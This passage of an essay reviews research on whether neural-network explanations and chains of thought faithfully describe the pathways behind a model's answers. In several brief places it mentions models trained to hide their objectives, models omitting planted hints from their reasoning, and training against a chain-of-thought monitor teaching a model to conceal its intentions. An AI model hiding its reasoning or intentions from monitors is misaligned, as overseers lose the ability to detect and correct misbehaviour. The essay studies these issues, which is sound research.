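In the normal run, s is 2 and d is 0. The answer depends only on s, and setting s to 0 removes it, so this description contains a single cause that passes the but-for test. It loses no information, since a is (s + d)/2 and b is (s − d)/2. It also makes the same predictions. For example, removing head A lowers s to 1 and d to −1, and the model still gives the answer.

The network still gives the same answer without head A, however we describe it. Whether we say the answer had one cause or two depends partly on the description we choose. We have less choice if heads A and B attend to different words, because a change to the prompt could then stop A from contributing while B still works. We couldn't predict that from a description with only one pathway.

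Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example in which a change of variables also changes how many of them lead directly to the answer. The task is to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. In one diagram, one variable records whether the left pair matches, another records whether the right pair matches, and the answer comes from comparing the two. The other diagram keeps the variable for the left pair, but its second variable works out the answer from all four objects, and the output copies that. Either diagram can be translated into the other without losing information, yet two variables lead to the answer in the first diagram and only one does in the second.

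An experiment could tell the diagrams apart if their variables were physical parts of a network. Flipping the record for the left pair would reverse the answer in the comparison diagram and change nothing in the all-at-once diagram. The translation makes the diagrams equivalent only if an intervention is also allowed to change how another variable is calculated. Geiger and colleagues argue that whether a system carries out an algorithm depends on which translations are allowed. They describe a network trained on this task in which researchers couldn't match the two comparisons to separate groups of neurons, but found both after rotating the layer's coordinates.

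### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search almost completely. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Several combinations of simpler operations produce XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

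The study first searched the network for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted, then looked for ways to read each neuron in those circuits as a logical operation. It found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. An algorithm passed only if copying those neurons' values from another input changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, with a total of 159 perfect matches to parts of the network.

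As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

Most of the 45,500 figure for the XOR network comes from interpreting the same circuit in different ways, so it isn't a count of pathways. The 85 circuits must also overlap heavily, because each hidden layer has only three neurons and every circuit needs at least one from each layer. At most three circuits could avoid sharing neurons. The experiment shows that many incompatible explanations meet the usual criteria, which is different from showing that the network is redundant.

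### Different circuits, same mechanism

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) similarly proves that, in language models, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. There are so many possible sets of connections that some must add up to nearly the same output, and small differences don't change the answer if the right one has a clear lead. But the model may not rely on a set of connections that happens to add up correctly.

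Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits indicate different mechanisms. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as A B C D … A B C, with D. The researchers used five sets of words, four from different frequency ranges and one mixed. They ran an automated circuit search three times on each set in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits found with words of similar frequency shared an average of only 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits found with different sets of words.

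The connections found for only one set of words weren't specialised for that set. When the researchers added them to the core that all five sets shared, accuracy on the other sets rose 81% to 97% as much as on the set the connections came from. The differences between the diagrams therefore don't show that the model copies rare words differently from common ones.

The same tests could detect two mechanisms when they existed. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised pair after a different cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

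Redundancy can still cause circuits to vary, since small differences in the data can decide which of several interchangeable connections a search keeps. But removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to less than half a percent, so the rest of the model couldn't do the task alone. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the circuits it obtained from different but defensible analytic choices were not functionally interchangeable.

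Another problem with counting the groups of neurons that can change an answer is that the count depends on how confident the model is. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found two groups with no neurons in common that could each change the answer in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 cases where the lead was larger. The cut-off of 4 was chosen after seeing some of the results.

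Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern. For example, twelve neurons might each lower the lead by 1 when patched. If the lead is 3.5, any four of them can reverse it, so the twelve contain three separate groups that can do so. If the lead is 6.5, reversing it takes seven neurons, and two separate groups would require fourteen. The neurons have the same effects in both cases, so the number of groups is weak evidence of the number of mechanisms.

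### Translations that do the work themselves

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers need a translation from the network's internal values to the algorithm's variables. They call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network if, under that translation, interventions on the network have the effects the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this standard excludes almost nothing if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

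- One could in principle list all the possible inputs.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- For each possible output, every layer has some state that produces it.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The researchers consider these assumptions reasonable for language models. The result is possible because, if a layer still contains the whole input, a flexible translation can read the input, run the algorithm itself and write back a state that leads to the required answer.

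They also trained such translations on the name task, using Pythia models and an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order of the names. The algorithm matched perfectly even in models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A perfect match therefore can't establish that a model contains a particular variable, let alone how many pathways lead from it.

Restricting the translation to a linear one helps. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and followed its progress on the task more closely. But they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear translations can also connect causally unrelated features. In one of its tests, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. A linear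 translation could also miss a variable that the model stores in a nonlinear form.

Testing on new inputs is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned translation no longer matched the algorithm well.

### Labels that miss the mechanism

Attribution graphs depend on similar choices, because their features have to be named and sorted into groups. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, a language model did this for Gemma-2-2B by describing each feature from examples of text that activate it, then grouping the descriptions.

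The researchers tried the method on about 200 addition prompts to see whether it would find anything like Haiku's estimate and last-digit pathways. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups were named for an arithmetic mechanism. About 65% were named for something visible in the prompt, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and 29% were general groups for producing a number.

The groups nevertheless did well on standard checks in a sample of 20 graphs. Given a group's description, a language model picked the one feature that belonged to the group from ten candidates 87% of the time, where chance is 10%. It identified texts that activated the group with 70% accuracy, where chance is 50%. These checks measure whether a group's members belong together, so a group for the digit 4 can pass easily without explaining how the model adds. Gemma may not add the way Haiku does, but it must use some method,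 and the labels hardly describe one. *ADAG* may be better suited to this problem, because it describes groups by which parts of the prompt influence them and which outputs they influence.

The choice of units can also remove a pathway from the graph. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", the automated method found a Vermont group among Gemma's learned features but not among its neurons. Someone who saw only the neuron graph might conclude that the model got from Burlington to Montpelier without the intermediate step of Vermont. Across 100 questions about capitals, the method placed 60% of features in a group but only 22% of neurons.

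Learned features have limits too, because they belong to a replacement model, the imperfect copy of the original model used to build each attribution graph. The cases that Lindsey and colleagues published come from the roughly one quarter of prompts for which the graphs gave them satisfying insight. Even in these cases, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The corrections for the replacement model's errors have no interpretation. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain why a head attended where it did.

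These gaps make it hard to interpret a missing pathway. When Haiku wrote rhyming poems, the researchers found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked the relevant features.

### Ruling descriptions out

Interventions on the real model can rule out many descriptions. A diagram that went straight from Dallas to Austin would have no Texas step, so it couldn't predict that replacing Texas with California makes Haiku answer "Sacramento". But some interventions are weaker tests than they look, because Lindsey and colleagues hold the activity of earlier layers at chosen values while they intervene, which guarantees that effects on features in those layers agree with the graph. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's answer.

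Simplicity is less decisive. It counts against a translation that is more complicated than the network it explains, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Another option is to fix the level of description in advance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that this is unavoidable because, if any level were allowed, two models would count as working the same way whenever they gave the same outputs. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) instead looks for quantities that don't depend on the chosen features. It treats a run through the layers as a process over time and calculates eigenvalues, numbers that describe how the model's state changes. Different researchers should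 get the same numbers, but they would still need to work out which facts or words the numbers correspond to.

More than one description of a model may pass every test. Méloux and colleagues compare such descriptions to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Either description is adequate for predicting and controlling the model. Similarly, the two identical heads can be described as one pathway or two for this purpose, provided the description allows for one head failing without the other.

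Suppressing either of Haiku's addition pathways leaves the other mostly intact. A diagram that merged them couldn't predict this, which is a good reason to count them as two.

The evidence for two routes from Dallas to Austin is weaker. The swap supports the route through Texas, but the main evidence for the shortcut is a direct arrow in the attribution graph. That arrow could appear because the replacement model left out an intermediate step. A useful test would be to remove all detectable information about Texas from Haiku itself and measure whether "Dallas" still raised the logit of "Austin" more than the logits of other capitals.

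If several pathways operate, researchers need to find them and test them together, as they did with GPT-2 small's name movers and backup heads. But if several descriptions fit one mechanism, there may be no further component to find, and researchers should look for an input or intervention for which the descriptions predict different results. Someone who treated Makou and colleagues' 15 circuits for each model as 15 ways of copying a word would be looking for differences that the tests didn't find.

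## Which pathway a written explanation should be judged against

Researchers may agree that two pathways led a model to its answer, and that its written explanation describes one of them, but still disagree about whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace the vagueness to explanations themselves. Someone who attributes an answer to certain words in the prompt could mean that the answer depended on those words, or that those words were enough to produce it.

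Each reading has its own measure:

comprehensiveness = full score − score without the named parts (higher is better)

sufficiency = full score − score with only the named parts (lower is better)

Shanklin and colleagues show that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Redundancy alone can cause this, even when both measures describe the model accurately. Suppose cues A and B can each add 0.6 to a score but add no more than 0.6 together, and cue C adds 0.3, for a full score of 0.9. Removing C lowers the score by 0.3, while removing A doesn't change it because B still adds 0.6, so an explanation that names C has better comprehensiveness. Keeping only A leaves the score 0.3 below the full score, while keeping only C leaves it 0.6 below, so an explanation that names A has better sufficiency.

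Researchers have defended versions of at least six standards:

| Standard | An explanation meets it if |
|---|---|
| Every important pathway | it describes every pathway that contributed more than a stated amount, and how they combined |
| One sufficient pathway | it describes an active pathway, or a set of them, that would have produced the answer with the other pathways off |
| Largest effect | the pathway it describes contributed more than any other, by a stated measure |
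| Correct higher-level description | its steps correspond to parts of the network, and changing those parts changes the answer as the steps imply |
| Dependence on the text | changing or removing the written steps changes the answer |
| Reader's needs | a particular reader can use it to answer their question about the model correctly |

### Four conditions for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues combine several of these standards. They define a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the computation behind an answer, which in practice means a simplified causal model that keeps the important parts. They set four conditions for a chain of thought:

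- Causal relevance: each step matters to the conclusion. If replacing a step with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, the step is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else. In the triangle problem, the prompt might contain a false hint that the three sides add up to 32. If the model copies 32 without mentioning the hint, its earlier steps may all be correct, but they don't account for the answer.
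- Completeness: the chain discloses every critical cause, though it needn't match the internal computation piece by piece.
- Soundness: the reasoning follows the appropriate norms, such as those of logic or law.

Soundness fits poorly with the other three conditions. The paper says that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason incorrectly, but then calls all four conditions jointly necessary. If a model makes a mistake in addition, an accurate explanation has to include that mistake. Soundness is a reason to trust the answer, but it isn't evidence that the explanation matches the model's process.

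Completeness and causal relevance conflict when an answer is overdetermined and researchers test one step at a time. Suppose a chain works out the answer in two ways, and the model uses both although either would be enough. Negating only one leaves the answer unchanged, so each counts as irrelevant, but a chain that left one out would be incomplete. Negating both together should change the answer unless the model has a third route, so a joint test would remove the conflict.

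Barez and colleagues also describe a weaker standard, the causal chain of thought. Each written step must correspond to internal activity that measurably affects later steps and the answer, but the chain may omit other pathways. A reader then knows that the steps shown contributed, but not whether anything else did. This seems a more realistic goal for models with parallel pathways, provided that a step can count as having a measurable effect even if removing it alone doesn't change the answer.

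### Can one narrative describe only one pathway?

A written explanation can describe several simultaneous pathways even though language is sequential, because a text doesn't have to mention processes in the order in which they happen. Barez and colleagues argue that a sequential narrative can capture "at most one of many simultaneous causal pathways", but their own paper describes how a model might find √144 by recalling that 12 × 12 = 144, running a square-root algorithm and matching similar problems from its training, all at once.

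The claim therefore needs another premise, and Barez and colleagues appeal to superposition, in which several features share the same space in a model's vectors. Superposition makes pathways hard to tell apart, but it would also make a single pathway hard to describe accurately. The number of pathways is a better reason when hundreds of neurons each push slightly towards an answer, since nobody could read the full list. But an explanation can group the neurons, as "it's around 92 and ends in 5" does for Haiku's addition.

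The most plausible premise is that models lack access to their own pathways. Attention lets a model read vectors from earlier positions, but those vectors may contain no usable record of how it reached an answer, and training may never have taught it to put such a record into words. This would be a limit of particular models and might change. Pres and colleagues include internal mechanisms among the things models could learn to describe, such as why an activation patch would change an output.

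The claim is stronger for reasoning that a model writes before answering. Such text normally states facts and results, not the processes behind them. If two pathways both promote "Texas", the model writes the word once, and the text is the same as if either pathway had acted alone. To reveal both, the model would have to add a sentence about its own processing.

Barez and colleagues also make a weaker claim, that models often give only one narrative even when other pathways mattered. The evidence supports this much better. To test the stronger claim, researchers could take a model in which interventions have confirmed two pathways and ask it to list every way it reached the answer. They would then disable one pathway and ask again. If the second list reliably left out only the disabled pathway, a single narrative would have captured both pathways.

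### Is leaving out a pathway unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues want explanations to include every important pathway because people rely on chains of thought as evidence. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and estimate that 217 of them base their methods or safety arguments on the assumption that the chain is a true account of the model's computation. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 do.

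Requiring an explanation to cover every pathway may seem stricter than the standard we apply to each other, since people also give tidy reasons for decisions they made in other ways. Barez and colleagues reply that we can check people's accounts in critical fields against documents and licences, that training can teach models to hide their objectives, and that we can inspect a model's internals in ways we can't inspect a person's mind. These are good reasons to verify explanations but weaker reasons to require every pathway, since we could also check an explanation that covered only one.

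In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava reply that an incomplete chain can still be faithful. They gave three small models questions with planted hints, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains didn't mention it. But many of those chains still affected the answer. In many settings, replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting it did so in 60%.

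The researchers then generated many chains for each question. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90% of cases. They take this as a sign that single chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. However, more attempts can only raise the chance of finding at least one mention. If every chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 attempts would find a mention 89% of the time, but a reader normally sees only one chain. When the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, the small models rarely mentioned it, no matter how many chains the researchers generated.

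The exact rates are also uncertain because the language model used to detect mentions often disagreed with human annotators. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the mentions annotators had marked. The results of the other tests still held when the researchers kept only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

Omission is still worth distinguishing from falsehood, because a chain of thought that leaves out the shortcut from Dallas to Austin is incomplete but not false. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that they can't separate two kinds of omission. A model may follow one pathway that uses the hint and not mention it for lack of space, or it may follow several pathways and describe one that doesn't involve the hint. In both cases, a reader can't tell from the chain of thought whether the hint mattered.

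### Is one sufficient pathway enough?

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) offers the best case for naming a single pathway. Two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest. If either match is enough to burn it down, naming one arsonist explains the fire. If it takes both, naming one leaves the fire only partly explained. By this rule, an explanation of Haiku's sum has to include both the estimate and the last digit, but "Texas, so Austin" is adequate if the route through Texas was enough to produce the answer.

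That paper's definition of cause counts each match as a cause when either is enough on its own. Halpern's 2015 version counts only the two matches together as a cause, and each match as part of it, so it gives less support to naming just one match as the cause.

A standard that accepts any sufficient cause lets the explainer choose the most flattering one. For example, if a lending model rejects someone because of both their income and their ethnicity, and either alone would have led to rejection, an explanation that names only income would meet the standard.

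Halpern and Pearl's answer is to make explanation relative to what the listener knows. In an example they borrow, a man who worked in asbestos manufacturing gets lung cancer. Someone who knows about his job but not about asbestos needs to hear how the fibres cause cancer, and someone who knows about asbestos needs to hear about his job. Similarly, citing the low income doesn't answer a regulator who already knows about it and suspects discrimination. This preserves the standard only by making it depend on what the reader needs.

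### Which pathway has the largest effect?

In the United States, lenders who reject an applicant must state the "principal reasons" and, under the official interpretation, may not leave any of them out. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the interpretation doesn't prescribe a method for selecting these reasons. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, apply a related standard to language models by testing whether they mention influential factors more often than unimportant ones. An explanation that mentioned every factor would include all the important ones but tell the reader little.

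Models don't necessarily give their most accurate explanations about the features that influence them most. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that the features most relevant to a task tended to cause more misleading explanations than sensitive demographic features did. Overall, the link between a feature's influence and misleading explanations was weak, but it was strong in data on income and employee turnover.

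The larger problem is that "largest" depends on the measure. Researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, proposed choosing the principal reasons by Shapley value, which averages the difference a factor makes over every order in which one could add the factors. The same calculation for GPT-2 small's two groups of heads uses the drops in logit difference from removing each group:

name movers: (0.28 + 1.00) ÷ 2 = 0.64

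backups: (0.30 + 1.02) ÷ 2 = 0.66

The first number in each sum is the drop from removing that group alone, and the second is the further drop from removing it after the other group. The backups get a slightly higher Shapley value than the name movers, although in the undisturbed run they contribute only 0.57 directly, compared with 2.52 for the name movers. The Shapley value credits the backups with contributions they would make only if the name movers failed.

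Defenders of this standard can reply that researchers should choose the measure to suit the question. The direct contribution better measures what produced a particular answer, while the Shapley value also reflects robustness. Even with the right measure, though, if the estimate had a bigger effect on Haiku's sum than the last digit, an explanation that mentioned only the estimate would meet the standard without explaining why the answer was 95 and not 94. The standard works better for ranking causes than for picking one.

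### Describing the process and taking part in it

An explanation can be a correct higher-level description without listing components. "It's around 92 and ends in 5" would qualify, because each half corresponds to a group of features, and when researchers suppressed each group separately, the results were roughly as expected.

This standard may be too easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm can be matched to a network if the translation between them is flexible enough. Vague descriptions also pass easily, since "the model added the numbers" is true of every method of addition. Researchers can restrict the translation in advance, test it on new inputs and prefer descriptions that support more predictions. For example, "the model added the numbers" doesn't help them predict what will happen when they suppress the features for last digits.

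The dependence standard instead treats the written reasoning as part of the process that produces the answer. In a study of small arithmetic models, Wang and colleagues distinguish it from consistency, which requires only that the written steps and the answer be correct. Under their stricter definition, the answer must follow from the written step whatever the prompt contains, so a model that uses both the step and the prompt would fail. Jia and colleagues similarly count any direct route from the prompt to the answer as a shortcut that makes a chain of thought unfaithful.

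Basu and Chakraborty call it a necessary condition of faithfulness that removing a step changes the answer. Overdetermination is a counterexample, since the model may have used a step that another step duplicates. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, avoid part of this problem by giving a step credit for being necessary, sufficient or both:

true-thinking score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) ÷ 2

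One test slightly changes the numbers in a reasoning step, makes the model answer immediately and measures how much the probability of its original answer changes. Necessity is the change when the earlier steps are intact, and sufficiency is the change when the numbers in the earlier steps are altered too. If two steps each fully support the answer, altering the second has no effect while the first is intact (necessity 0), but has a full effect once the first is wrong (sufficiency 1). The second step's score is the average of the two, 0.5, whereas a removal test would give it 0.

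The question stays intact in all four conditions, so the score doesn't help when the duplicate is a hidden route from the question. A model that can answer directly may do so in every condition, and the step would then score 0 even if it was also an active sufficient cause. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, more than 30% of the steps from the large model Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those from Qwen3.6-35B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative, but the test doesn't measure how many of them were active causes that a hidden route duplicated.

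Text can also fully determine an answer without describing how the answer was reached. Jacovi and Goldberg studied systems in which one component highlights words in a text and a second classifies the text from the highlighted words alone, so the second component necessarily uses the highlights. But the first component could signal its verdict through the pattern of highlights, perhaps by placing them near the beginning for one class and near the end for another, and the second could ignore what the words mean. For one such system, a separate classifier that saw only the pattern could predict the verdict on film reviews 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The system may not have used this signal, but its design allowed it to.

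Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should judge an explanation by the causal story readers take from it. A reader who sees highlighted words assumes that their meaning mattered. Similarly, a reader who sees "Texas, so Austin" assumes that the model used the fact about Texas.

### What a reader needs

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) cites research in which people judged explanations mainly by their usefulness and relevance, and less by how probable they were. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses two ratings, legibility and coverage. Legibility is how well a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the chain contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its output. A rater who sees only the text can judge whether the reasoning would lead a person to the answer, but not whether the model used it.

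People who monitor models for misbehaviour don't need an account of every pathway if the text reveals a harmful plan in time for someone to stop it. Studies that Barez and colleagues cite suggest that chains of thought often do reveal misbehaviour, especially on tasks that models can't do without writing out their reasoning. But training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its intentions.

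But useful explanations can be false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with highlighted words, but they would learn nothing true from the highlights about how the system works. Barez and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which a medical model copies a diagnosis from similar patients in its training data and then justifies it from a textbook. The justification helps a doctor check the diagnosis, but hides the risk that the model may fail on unusual patients.

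The standard still applies if the reader's question is about the model. A doctor can check whether a diagnosis is right using a textbook argument, however the model reached it, so the explanation doesn't need to be faithful for that purpose. But to predict whether the model will be right about the next patient, the doctor needs an explanation that is faithful at least on the points that affect the prediction. A reader's needs can therefore determine how much an explanation may leave out, but they can't make a false statement about the process faithful.

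### Faithfulness by degrees

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should ask whether a method of explanation is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs, rather than whether it is simply faithful or not. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", since an explanation is an approximation that loses information and will always differ from the model on some input.

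Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, put a number on this for chains of thought. They work out which earlier steps each step needs according to the text, then measure how much information the model actually draws from earlier steps:

unfaithful share = information from steps beyond the stated support ÷ information from all earlier steps

If the earlier steps supply 3 bits of information towards a conclusion, and 2 of those bits come from the steps the text relies on, the unfaithful share is a third. The measure takes the question as given, so it counts only the information the steps add. A hidden route straight from the question to the answer wouldn't raise the unfaithful share, though many researchers would regard it as the main sign of unfaithfulness.

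Grading an explanation also leaves researchers to decide which standard to use. An account of GPT-2 small that mentions only the name movers covers 82% of what the name movers and their backups contribute directly, but only 49% of their combined Shapley value.

### Verdicts on four cases

The table applies the six standards to four accounts. Haiku gave the first after answering 95, and the second is what it might add after answering "Austin". The third is a researcher's account of GPT-2 small that leaves out the backup heads. In the fourth, a model writes a correct chain of reasoning about the triangle before answering, but could also have reached 30 directly from the question.

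| Standard | "I carried the 1" | "Texas, so Austin" | "Three heads copied Mary's name" | "The hypotenuse is 13, so 30" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every important pathway | Fails | Fails if the shortcut mattered | Depends on the cut-off | Fails if the direct route was active |
| One sufficient pathway | Fails | Passes if the Texas route was enough | Passes, since "Mary" still wins with the backups off | Passes if the model used the chain |
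| Largest effect | Fails | Unknown | Passes by direct contribution, narrowly fails by Shapley value | Depends on the share of each route |
| Correct higher-level description | Fails | Passes the swap with California | Passes for the ordinary run, fails after ablation | Passes if editing the 13 changes the answer to match |
| Dependence on the text | Fails, because it came after the answer | Fails for the same reason | Doesn't apply | Fails if the answer survives deletion |
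| Reader's needs | Enough to check the sum, misleading about the method | Enough to check the answer, not to predict the effect of an edit | Enough to explain the answer, not to remove the behaviour | Enough to check the answer, not to rule out hidden reasoning |

Only the explanation about carrying does badly by almost every standard. Barez and colleagues call it "lossy, not false". That label fits the omission of the estimate, but not the carried 1, for which the attribution graph gave no evidence.

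The verdicts on "Texas, so Austin" vary mostly because measurements are missing. The first three would be clear if researchers knew how much the shortcut contributed and whether the route through Texas was enough alone. The verdict on dependence instead reflects when Haiku wrote the explanation. If Haiku had written the same words before its answer, they would have described the same facts, but the answer could have depended on them. The dependence standard therefore suits reasoning that a model can use as it writes, and is a poor test of explanations it gives afterwards.

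Researchers have most of the relevant measurements for the backup heads. They know roughly what the backups contributed and what they would have contributed without the name movers. They can still disagree about whether an explanation of "Mary" should mention the contribution the backups would have made but didn't.

In the triangle case, if the answer stayed the same after deletion, the chain would fail the dependence test. But that result wouldn't show whether the direct route had been active all along or became active only after the deletion. If it became active only then, the chain alone produced the original answer, and calling the chain a rationalisation would be a mistake.

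### Should a standard cover what would have happened?

Every causal standard involves a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Even "the hypotenuse is 13, so the perimeter is 30" implies that a different hypotenuse would have given a different perimeter. The standards differ in which changes an explanation has to account for, such as a user changing the input, an engineer editing a stored fact, or a researcher disabling part of the network.

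According to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, many tests of faithfulness assume that two models reason in the same way if and only if they make the same predictions. If a model has a silent backup that never acts in normal use, a copy without the backup gives the same output for every input. Under this assumption, the two models reason alike, and an explanation of either need not mention the backup. The assumption is too strong as a general definition of reasoning, because different mechanisms can give identical outputs. But it explains why an ordinary user can ignore a backup that no input would ever activate.

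Barez and colleagues expect more from a complete explanation, because they want readers to be able to use it to predict the model's behaviour. Pres and colleagues likewise judge a model's description of itself by whether it matches the model's behaviour on other inputs, for example when the model says it would refuse one request but not another. An explanation can be accurate about one run and still fail this test in ordinary use. Suppose a loan model rejects an applicant for low income and high debt, either of which is enough for a rejection. A notice that mentions only income gives a real cause, but if the applicant earns more and applies again with the same debt, the model will reject them again. Shanklin and colleagues say one purpose of these notices is to help applicants see where they fell short, so the notice should have included both reasons.

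The loan applicant needs to know about the second cause because people's incomes change. Users of GPT-2 small don't need to know about the backup heads, since no prompt will delete the name movers, but an engineer who plans to delete the name movers does. So it seems reasonable to require an explanation to cover the changes its reader is likely to make or encounter, and to require more only if it is presented as covering more.
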